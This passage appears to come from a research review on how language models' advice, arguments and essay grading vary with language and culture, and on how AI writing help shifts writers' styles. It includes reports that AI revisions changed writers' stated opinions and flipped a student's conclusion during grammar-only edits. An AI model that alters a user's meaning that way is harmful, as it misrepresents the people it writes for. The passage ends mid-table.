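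*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test using a logically valid but absurd argument: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The models more often accepted the logic in English and more often rejected the conclusion in Chinese. In Chinese they also gave more weight to a person's situation when explaining behaviour, and judged it more likely that two children who fight in kindergarten would become lovers as adults. Psychologists associate the patterns in the Chinese answers with East Asian respondents.

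The difference carried over to practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes an insurance company that wanted help choosing between two slogans. GPT leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in English and "Your family's future, your promise" when asked in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025) dispute the finding in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*. They mainly object that each of the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items. Asking the same four questions 100 times gives a more certain result for those questions, but doesn't show that four others would give the same result. They ran four experiments with 30 to 60 items each on eight newer models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, and found no overall effect of language in any experiment. GPT's answers differed by language in two experiments and ERNIE's in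 one. ERNIE also reproduced the original result on the circles.

Sun and Wang did not repeat the original study exactly. They wrote their own test items because the originals were not public, and they made the models justify every answer. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person, which may have hidden an effect of the language. The newer models may also differ from the older ones. The original effect could therefore be real for GPT-4 in 2023 but a poor guide to how a current model will respond in Chinese.

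Language has a clearer effect on the subject matter of answers. Tan and colleagues asked open questions about food, festivals, manners and daily habits without naming a culture. When the questions were in Chinese, 38–48% of the answers leaned towards East Asia, depending on the prompting method, and 8–14% still leaned towards the West. Someone who asks in Chinese what to cook for guests may well be told hotpot, which doesn't help a Chinese speaker in Malaysia who wanted something else. These results also don't show that advice on personal matters, such as an unhappy marriage, changes with the language.

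### Changing the language or naming the culture

A user who wants answers closer to the norms of their own country can write in its language, name the country, or do both. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared these options in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). They gave ten models 63 survey items in 11 languages, repeated each prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 responses. The items came from the World Values Survey and the Hofstede survey, which began as a study of employees at a large international company.

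For each question, they calculated the correlation across countries between the models' answers and people's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. The table gives the average correlations.

| Prompt | Hofstede survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

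Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but mostly didn't bring them closer to the norms of the people who speak it. Naming the culture was more effective, especially in English. The most effective method therefore requires users to write in English and describe themselves as foreigners. The comparison across languages also fills a gap left by Tao and colleagues, who proposed cultural prompting as a remedy but had tested it only in English.

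The results differ greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the pattern of answers across 23 questions. In Arabic, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.26 with Egyptians' answers and 0.69 with Germans' answers. When the prompt was in English and named the culture, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39, so the remedy worked for Egypt. It failed for India, where the correlations with Indian and German answers were 0.25 and 0.67 in Hindi, and 0.20 and 0.67 in English with the culture named.

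Naming a culture in the prompt can also turn the answer into a caricature. Asked for the ideal job of a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, with stops for craft beer. When answering as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade". These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less crude. The better correlations in English could come from the same source as the caricatures. A model that has learned from English text what outsiders think of Russians can get the big differences between countries right, such as how religious people are, even if its answers don't sound like those of anyone in Russia.

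In the dilemma audit, naming the country changed the advice modestly. Across the nine countries other than the US, the average score for prompts in the local language was 3.94 without a country and 3.74 with one. Nigeria is the clearest comparison because all its prompts were in English. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score from 4.17 to 3.77. The change was larger for Mexico, and in Brazil the advice became slightly more individualist. By contrast, Pourdavood found no significant effect of naming a country on the advice of an earlier Claude model.

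When the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English made little difference on average. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. A Korean user who switches from English to Korean could therefore get advice from Claude that puts more weight on family and advice from Gemini that puts less.

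Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require users to say where they are from. Five copies of a model play characters from different parts of the world, answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The model then combines the results. With GPT-4o in English, the share of answers that a panel of model judges considered free of cultural bias rose from 69% to 86%. However, the characters are few and specific (a 30-year-old public health worker in Nairobi represents Africa), and their instructions are to turn cultural details into general principles. An answer can be judged free of bias because it contains little that is specific to anyone, and such an answer is of little use to a person deciding whether to leave home.

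### Local norms and universal rights

These methods raise the question of how far advice should follow local norms. One argument for following them comes from counselling. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) borrows the field's term "cultural encapsulation" for broad solutions that ignore a person's culture. A chatbot that tells the eldest child to take the job abroad because "it's your life" may overlook that the younger siblings cannot manage alone and that the extended family would see leaving as a failure of duty. The user has to live with these consequences, whatever the chatbot's developer thinks of them.

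Matching a national average is a poor goal for advice. In the dilemma audit, India's survey figure for the woman's career is 1.00, so only advice scored as "strongly collectivist" would match it perfectly. Such advice would probably tell her to give up the job. She has already said that she does not want to, and repeating the majority's opinion would not help her.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) raise a broader objection in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, concluding that representing more cultures increases the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs. They put World Values Survey questions to five older models and checked the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some models agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man", or that a husband should always know where his wife is. BLOOM, trained on 46 languages, was the least aligned with WEIRD countries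 and had the highest share of answers that violated at least one article (15.6%). GPT-4 had the lowest (11.9%).

The numbers support this only weakly. GPT-3.5, which the paper describes as the most WEIRD model, had almost the same violation rate as the Chinese model Qwen (13.9% and 14.0%), although Qwen was much less aligned with Western countries. Under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the order changed and GPT-3.5 had the highest rate (16.7%). Three of the five tested models also judged the answers, by majority vote. Their verdicts matched human ones in 91% of a sample of 150, but the 9% disagreement is large compared with the differences of two to four percentage points between models.

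Regardless of these rates, people within each culture disagree about social norms. When the survey asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, 91% of New Zealanders chose "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched the majority in Tajikistan would still contradict nearly a quarter of the people there, and a woman who asks a chatbot about a violent husband may well be one of them. Text in a language can be an even worse guide to its speakers' views than a survey, because a model that learns its norms from state media reflects the views of the state.

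Defenders of local fit can accept all this and reply that rights settle only a few of the questions people ask. Rights protect the woman who wants to keep her job and the person who refuses an arranged marriage, but they don't settle whether the eldest child should go abroad, whether to miss a religious event for a conference, or how to tell a manager that a plan is wrong. Fitting advice to the place can also mean taking into account which relative might mediate or what consequences a divorce would have there, without endorsing local opinion. Dissenters exist everywhere, and a model that always starts from personal choice poorly serves an American who wants to put her parents first.

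The strongest counterargument is that human rights are not a foreign standard. African, Arab and Southeast Asian governments have adopted their own charters, which differ in emphasis (the African one gives more weight to collective rights) but also commit them to dignity and equality. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of violations under all three and under the Universal Declaration. A developer could therefore set a minimum standard that no local norm overrides and let advice vary above it. The hard cases would then be those where family pressure doesn't amount to a violation but leaves someone with little real choice, as in the arranged marriage that relatives have already begun planning.

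Neither side has much evidence about what the people asking for advice want. The dilemma audit tested models with invented users, and Anthropic says it does not yet know which differences between languages its users would welcome. Its constitution sets out the values Claude should express but not how they should vary by language.

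## How models argue and what they score as a good argument

Norms about how to argue are harder to notice than the advice a model gives, because people tend to see an unfamiliar order of points as poor thinking. Linguists were disputing such norms decades before chatbots existed, and their dispute shows how easily people mistake a convention taught in school for a national trait.

### Paragraph order and national character

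The American linguist Robert Kaplan (1966), in *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education*, claimed that writers organise paragraphs differently depending on their first language. He had studied essays that foreign students wrote in English, and he drew a diagram for each group, with a straight line for English, a line circling the subject for "Oriental" writing, one that digressed and returned for Romance languages, and one that moved back and forth for Semitic languages. The article started contrastive rhetoric, the study of how the organisation of written argument differs between languages and school traditions.

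Later researchers described particular conventions more closely. John Hinds wrote about a four-part pattern of introduction, development, turn and conclusion, which has names in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (*ki-shō-ten-ketsu* in Japanese). Writers who follow it may delay stating their purpose. Hinds also introduced the term reader responsibility for the expectation that readers will work out connections for themselves. Ulla Connor and others then extended the field from student essays to research articles, grant proposals and business documents.

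Kaplan's evidence had a weakness, because a foreign student's English essay reflects her command of English, her schooling and what she thinks an American teacher wants, as well as her first language. Ryuko Kubota objected that the field set up a false opposition between East and West. In *Toward critical contrastive rhetoric*, Kubota and Lehner (2004) proposed that researchers expect people within a culture to write differently from one another and ask who benefits when one style counts as correct. *Literature Review of Contrastive Rhetoric* lists criticisms of the older work, including that it is deterministic and essentialist, meaning that it treats a habit as a fixed part of a people's nature. The review still defends the field's practical use, since teachers who know about other conventions are less likely to mistake them for errors.

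Argument structure also varies by genre. Japanese newspaper editorials and front-page columns are organized differently, although they share a language and a readership. A model that put the thesis last for every Japanese user would therefore be applying Kaplan's diagram, and that is no better than ignoring the user's background.

### The same argument in two orders

The usual vocabulary for the parts of an argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is what the writer wants the reader to accept, and the support is the evidence for it. The warrant is the reason why that evidence bears on the claim. A qualifier says how sure the writer is, and a rebuttal deals with an objection or exception. The student's essay about her town's main street could go like this:

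*The town should probably close its main street to cars. Two nearby towns did so, and their shops now have more customers. Our street is much like theirs. One shopkeeper worries about deliveries, but vans could come before ten.*

It could also go like this:

*One shopkeeper worries about deliveries if the main street closes to cars, but vans could come before ten. Two nearby towns closed streets much like ours, and their shops now have more customers. Our town should probably do the same.*

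Both versions contain the same claim, support (the two towns), warrant (the streets are alike), qualifier ("probably") and rebuttal (the vans), and neither is more logical. Readers of the first version know from the start what each fact is for, while readers of the second consider the facts before learning what the student wants.

Writers also differ in how much they leave unsaid. Many would omit the sentence about the streets being alike, because readers can supply it. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of arguments with their stated and unstated premises written out. People wrote 42.8% of the arguments, and models, mainly recent versions of GPT, wrote the rest. On average, about 41% of the premises were unstated. Models left fewer unstated than people did, which in Hinds's terms means the reader has less to fill in.

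### What goes missing when models write the essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and model argument. Its human texts are 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, where several invited writers answered one question, and 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) answered the same questions, producing 23,381 essays. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments and labeled which ones substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs of main arguments, its overlap labels matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

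Their main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that nobody else in the group makes. Suppose five people write about the main street. Two say that closing it would help the shops, and the other three each make a point of their own. Three of the five arguments are unique, so the rate is 60%. Larger groups contain more repeats, so Kim and colleagues compare groups at the same sample size, m:

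U_m = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d_i is the number of others that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With samples of three, each unmatched argument about the street scores 1. Each argument in the matching pair scores C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 3/6, because half the samples that contain it leave out the other. The rate is then (3 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 80%. The same five essays look more varied in a smaller sample, so the sample sizes have to be equal.

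The table gives the unique rates for people and for models that received only the question. The figures for supporting arguments come from smaller sets of essays that share a main argument.

| Arguments compared | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, main | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| *Boston Review*, main | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| *New York Times*, supporting | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| *Boston Review*, supporting | 42.2% | 16.3% |

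In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and dropping the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, or about the futility of trying to control suburban life. One argued that ideas of hygiene differ between societies and that these differences lead to misunderstandings, an argument no model made by default.

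Two features of the design widen the gap in main arguments. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, so the 3.4% shows that different companies' models have nearly the same typical answer, but not how much any one model varies. The human writers were also invited, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason not to invite two people who will say the same thing. Five people picked at random would probably repeat each other more. Neither feature explains why models also repeat each other's supporting arguments, although editors' choices may have affected the human figures there too.

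Models also supported their arguments in more general terms. People cited Hurricane Sandy or asked for bicycle lanes with a physical barrier, while models wrote "research indicates" or recommended independent oversight. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly reports that people drew more on personal experience and models more on statistics and logic. In debates with two clear sides, models also took a strong position less often, in 63.4% of essays compared with 76.1% for people.

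The models' essays also followed a more fixed order. They tended to open with the thesis, move into support and finish with a proposal, while human writers spent longer on the evidence. In the *New York Times* debates, a paragraph of support led straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time in model essays and 12.3% in human ones. This is the first direct evidence that the student's chatbot might behave as imagined. However, Kim and colleagues studied essays that models wrote themselves, and a model editing someone else's essay could be more restrained.

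### How much variety a prompt can restore

Kim and colleagues also asked each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible in claims, support and order. The share of main arguments that were unique then ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, so Gemini's were more varied than the human ones. But the models' arguments often differed from those people had made. A typical model recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together recovered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made.

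Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of the main arguments in these sets matched nothing in the human essays. These arguments are not necessarily strange or bad, because each debate had only about five human writers, and they left out many ordinary opinions.

More specific instructions had a limited effect. Even when the prompt supplied a human writer's main argument, tone and an anonymised biography, one model writing on behalf of different people produced unique supporting arguments only 18.4% of the time. The essays also kept most of their usual structure. A user can get a model to defend an unusual position, but the model will probably still rely on common supporting arguments.

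Memorised debates do not seem to explain the results. In the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, most of which took place after the training cutoffs of three of the models, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' main arguments.

The human baseline limits what anyone can conclude about culture. Two American publications chose the writers, so they are an elite even within the United States. The study shows that models' essays vary less than this elite's, but not which culture's style remains. Models that simply copied American opinion writing would have departed from the order of thesis, support and proposal, as some of the human essays from American forums do, even though that order may look like an American school essay.

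*Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) sums up five studies that compare 145 essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT on topics such as boxing and the lottery. ChatGPT's essays had a clear structure, with labels such as "this essay will". They contained far fewer words that show the writer's attitude or certainty, and few questions to the reader or personal asides. The studies cover one version of ChatGPT and only British writers, but they too found that a model's default English essay differs from those of a group of English speakers.

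### Argument in other languages

Models can write competent essays in languages other than English. *EssayBench* (2025) tested 15 models on Chinese essays, and the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, just ahead of the Chinese model Qwen-Max. All the models did better at argumentative and expository essays than at stories and descriptions. The scores measure quality, so they don't show whether the essays develop an argument as Chinese writers would.

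In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) came closer to studying the form of arguments. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, debated 71 motions in each of the six official UN languages. Every debate had eight turns, and each model kept the same role in a motion across languages. Lai extracted the claims from each turn and measured how similar in meaning each claim was to the closest earlier one, with 1 meaning identical.

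Chinese was the only language that differed consistently from English. Debates in Chinese returned to earlier claims more than debates in English did, by about 0.05 on all three language-processing systems that Lai used to compare meanings. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.034 for GPT-5.5 to 0.061 for Mistral Large 3 on the main system. Telling models to add something new at each turn reduced repetition in all languages but did not significantly narrow the gap.

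This is poor evidence for Kaplan's circle, despite the resemblance. A speaker who is rebutting or refining an earlier point can also score high. The gap also reversed on one of the three systems when Lai adjusted for the baseline similarity each system assigns to claims in each language. Most importantly, Lai compared models only with models. Without transcripts of Chinese and English speakers debating the same motions, nobody can tell whether the models have learned a Chinese way of arguing or just produce fewer ideas in Chinese.

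### Nationality signals inside a model

A model could also distinguish national styles internally without showing it in the text. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to predict the assigned nationality. At the best of 35 layers, it was right 96.8% of the time. A classifier that used only the words of the texts did no better than guessing.

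At the positions where the probe's signal was strongest, the British texts had more hedges, such as "perhaps" (3.4% against 2.3%), and the Chinese texts more often put descriptive words before a noun (61.6% against 54.8%). Jackson and colleagues had expected both differences, based on research on human writers. Boosters, such as "clearly", were also more common in the British texts, although an earlier study of journal abstracts had found more of them in Chinese-medium journals. None of these differences was significant across the full texts.

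The 96.8% is not very remarkable, because the probe may simply have detected the instruction. The prompt told the model which nationality to adopt, and the model can draw on its prompt at every word it writes. The same six descriptions also appeared in both the texts used to train the probe and those used to test it. Jackson and colleagues did not alter the internal signal to see whether the writing changed. The null result is more useful to a student, since this model wrote much the same prose whether it was told to be British or Chinese.

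### Which essays score well

If the automatic evaluators that developers use in post-training favour a narrow range of arguments, later models can become narrower too. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators, including two reward models. More often than not, all six favoured an essay whose main argument also appeared in other essays over one whose main argument was unique. Among human essays, the shared argument won in 59% to 75% of debates, though the lowest figure was not statistically significant. When a person and a model made the same main argument, both reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate. An evaluator trained on creative writing had no clear preference.

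Some of this preference may be deserved, since arguments can be common because they are good, and the study did not measure which arguments were better. But a developer who trains on these scores would still reward common arguments written in the models' usual form.

Human readers can also favour model essays. In a Korean study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to six essays by school students and 24 by four older models, including GPT-4o. On a 100-point scheme with 16 criteria, the model essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays averaged 53.44.

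Spelling norms and a suitably formal register accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7%. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 marks for register were also the maximum. The students did better on creative content (4.44 points, against 0.56 to 2.78 for the models) and on natural Korean phrasing (3.89, against 2.22 to 3.06). Readers agreed much less on these criteria than on the total, so the criteria are a weaker guide to who wrote better.

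The scheme gives half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework it draws on gives expression 10 points out of 45. Even if expression had its official weight, and content and organisation kept their weights relative to each other, the models would still lead by about 19 points, because they also scored much higher on organisation (9.1 out of 10, against 5.4).

The sample has only two student essays from each level of school. The gap shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school, so much of it reflects the writing of young children. The readers had helped design the scheme after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they recorded a guess about the source of each essay as they marked it. Even so, the breakdown shows how a model can score higher than students in total but lower on the criterion closest to sounding Korean.

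### AI graders and writers' first languages

A grader that rewards polish could disadvantage people who write in a second language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained on 480 marked essays from TOEFL, a widely used test of English. The model graded 12,100 other TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. It placed 77.79% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as human raters had.

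Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale with a maximum of 5, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Among essays that human raters had put in the low band, the model moved 52% of the European group's to a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's. The mix of training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

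Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be marking down features of East Asian writers' English that should not count, or the bands may be so broad that European writers really are nearer the top of each one. Gayed's figures fit the second explanation well. Human raters put 61.2% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17.1% of Japanese speakers' essays, and a group that does better overall will usually also sit higher within each band. Across the 11 languages, the model scores groups more generously when more of their essays are in the high band (rank correlation 0.96).

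A fair grader would therefore have produced much the same pattern, and so would a biased grader if the human raters shared its bias. The public data contain only the bands, so researchers would need the raters' original scores to measure any unfairness in the grader beyond the raters' own.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked whether a model grades essays less accurately when it can tell that the writer is not a native speaker. GPT-4o guessed the language background of American school students from about 5,600 argumentative essays and scored the essays in separate sessions. For non-native writers, its scores were further from the human scores when it had guessed their background correctly.

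The guesses were right about 82% of the time, but around 90% of the students were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have done better. The guessing and scoring were separate, so a correct guess cannot have changed a score directly. The essays with the most signs of a second language may be both the easiest to identify and the hardest to grade. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier test of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by first language.

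Style has a clearer effect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two AI graders penalised informal language more than any other feature tested, in mathematics and programming as well as essays, even when the prompt told them not to. The suggested cause, still a hypothesis, is that formal writing dominates the training text and informal writing there often comes with poor content. The penalty affects anyone who usually explains things informally, whatever their first language. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that written feedback can be skewed too. When students were labelled as English learners, models commented on supposed language problems at the expense of argument and evidence.

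Hershcovich and colleagues propose a way of judging literary interpretations that would also suit essays. Evaluators would judge factual errors, the quality of the support and the plausibility of the conclusion separately, so that they could credit a well-supported reading they disagree with. Hershcovich and colleagues also want marking schemes adapted locally, and evidence that the scores mean the same thing, before anyone pools results across languages. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), which presents German school essays with quality ratings, warns that its findings may not apply in countries with different expectations of an argument. Under the proposal, a scheme for the student's district could give her full marks for how well the two towns support her claim and score the position of her thesis separately, with each school deciding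 how much that score counts, if at all.

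## What AI assistance does to writers from different cultures

Writers who use AI help can reject or change anything the model offers, so their essays need not resemble those that models write alone. How close the resemblance is depends partly on when they get the help. A suggestion in the middle of a sentence gives them an alternative to an idea they are still forming, while a revision comes after they have said what they think.

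### How a suggestion gets into a text

Many email programs and word processors show suggestions as grey text after the cursor. The program sends a language model what the writer has typed so far, and the model predicts how the text might continue. The writer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The model then uses any accepted text in making its next prediction. If a student types "Closing the main street would" and accepts "help local shops", the next suggestion will probably be about shops too, and she may never write about other effects, such as noise outside the school.

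Suggestions can also influence people who don't accept them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a model the researchers had told to take one side. They often judged suggestions before working out their own ideas, and then built on the suggested ones. Topics the model raised were more likely to appear in the final essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers did not notice this influence and felt fully in control. Ordinary autocomplete also suggests topics, but it is less one-sided, so its effect may be smaller.

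AI assistance can make different people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes two earlier experiments that found this effect. Padmakumar and He found it in argumentative essays, and Doshi and Hauser found it in stories, although the stories also got better. If everyone's writing converges, some groups may have to change theirs more than others.

### Indians and Americans with the same autocomplete

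In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. They randomly assigned people in each country to write with suggestions from GPT-4o (36 Indians and 29 Americans) or without them (24 Indians and 29 Americans). Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four tasks. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared whenever the writer paused. The model received the topic but not the writer's country.

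| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Indians' time per task | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Americans' time per task | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy in guessing the country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy in guessing the country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The time savings did not differ significantly between Indians and Americans. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians had a lower writing speed per accepted suggestion. But this measure divides a person's overall writing speed, including words typed by hand, by the number of suggestions accepted, so it tends to fall for anyone who accepts more. Indians accepted 25% of suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%. Suggestions supplied about 53% of the text in the Indians'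 essays and 42% in the Americans'.

To measure similarity, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and style. They then compared texts on the same topic using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

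Some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is unrelated to culture, because any two people who accept phrases from the same model will sound more alike. Suggestions also made texts more alike within each country. A better test of how far each group moved towards the other compares people with suggestions in one country to people without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to that of unaided Indians. Indians therefore moved more, but both effects are small. They are also less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest, because those tests treat thousands of pairs of texts from 118 people as independent.

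The emails provide the strongest evidence of a change in style. A simple classifier predicted each writer's country from the embeddings, and its accuracy on emails fell to 60% when writers had suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, because 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The emails were requests for leave, which rarely mention foods or festivals, so the classifier had probably relied on how people wrote. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indians' grammatical errors. Only the Indians' vocabulary changed. They repeated words more than Americans did without suggestions, but this difference disappeared with suggestions.

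The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Without suggestions, 3 out of 24 chose Christmas, and with them 5 out of 36 did, which is almost the same share. Sushi appeared in none of the essays written without suggestions and in three of those written with them.

The descriptions of Indian food and festivals changed more noticeably. One person writing without suggestions described making chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with suggestions, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice. An essay about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, while one written with them mentioned sweets, gifts, family gatherings and "traditional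 Indian breakfast items". An Indian writer has little reason to call her own breakfast Indian unless she is explaining it to a foreigner. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as writing with a "Western gaze".

The examples in each pair come from different people, so nobody knows what the second writer would have written alone. The Diwali essay written with suggestions also mentions oil lamps and fireworks, so it kept some local detail. Because everyone wrote in English, the experiment doesn't show how suggestions would affect someone writing in Hindi or Tamil.

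### A preference that Indians and Americans share

Earlier psychological research suggests that Americans tend to prefer logical arguments, which take a side and support it step by step. People in India and East Asia reportedly prefer dialectical arguments, which weigh opposing views and look for a middle ground. An assistant could use this research to adapt its arguments to a user's country.

Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, tested the expectation that Indians would prefer the dialectical style more than Americans would. GPT-4 wrote replies in both styles to Reddit discussions that were hostile to gay people or Muslims, and 99 people in India and the United States chose the more constructive reply in each pair. Americans chose the dialectical reply 73% of the time and Indians 65%. The difference is small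 enough to be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the one expected. GPT-4, given the same task, chose the dialectical reply 84% of the time. It gave politeness and balance as reasons more often than people did, while people put more weight on logic and facts.

An assistant that gave Americans the logical replies would therefore have got most of their choices wrong. This supports Kubota's objection to dividing writers into East and West, but it doesn't show that Indians and Americans like the same arguments in general. The word "constructive" may favour compromise, and a reply can seem constructive without being convincing. The styles also differed in hostility in at least some pairs, so some people may simply have preferred the milder reply. For example, one logical reply said that Islamic society must eradicate its bigotry, while a dialectical reply from the same stance distinguished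 extremists from ordinary Muslims. Indians and Americans also saw different discussions.

In the second part of the study, another 103 people wrote comments. Half wrote alone, and half wrote a draft of at least 20 words before asking GPT-4 to make it more constructive. Those who used GPT-4 accepted 62% of its revisions. When other people compared comments from the two groups, Indian readers preferred the revised ones 66% of the time and American readers 62%. This is evidence that Indian writers' comments were better accepted by readers in their own country after GPT-4 revised them, although the readers judged only how constructive the comments were.

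The revised comments were no more alike in meaning than the unaided ones (average similarity 0.42 and 0.41). Shahid and colleagues suggest this was because the writers had already expressed an opinion in their drafts before using the model. Their instructions to GPT-4 also included the writer's country and position, unlike those in the autocomplete experiment. They could not test whether Indians' comments had become more like Americans' because the two groups were commenting on different discussions.

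An AI revision can misrepresent a writer's views even if it keeps the text distinct from other people's. The researchers found 12 cases in which GPT-4 had changed the writer's opinion. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 rewrote the comment to support it. This error is most likely for people with mixed views, because the model can easily mistake them for full supporters of one side.

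### What revision removes

American writers lose some of their own style too. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the second group let the model write much of the text. Compared with people writing without AI, these heavy users were 69% more likely to take a neutral position and used about half as many pronouns. They also cited experts more often and favoured statistics over personal experience. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

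The participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have started with weaker opinions or less to say. Participants who used it only for information or advice wrote much like people working without it.

A second test in the same paper avoids this problem. It used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts using an expert's comments, and three recent models then revised the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%, while the models cut pronouns by 40–60%. The models also shifted the meaning of different essays in a common direction. Models can therefore change an essay much more than its author would, even when the draft already contains the argument. Based on examples, the paper reports that the models also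 frequently changed the student's conclusion and pulled essays towards support for self-driving cars.

The paper also concludes that models change too much when asked for minimal edits, but the instruction for those edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is not a minimal edit. Requests to correct grammar changed the meaning much less. With GPT-5-mini, the average shift on one measure was 0.013 for a grammar request alone and 0.042 when the model also received the expert's comments, which often asked for content changes. Grammar requests still caused some serious errors. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and swapped the advantages and drawbacks, so the reason contradicted the conclusion.

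Second-language writers have more to gain from revision because they make more errors, but they may also lose ways of addressing the reader. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 English essays by students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The models corrected errors and kept the main points. The table shows how often some features appeared per 1,000 words.

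| Version | "We", "you", "our" | Questions to the reader | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 17.16 | 1.11 | 7.97 | 9.26 |
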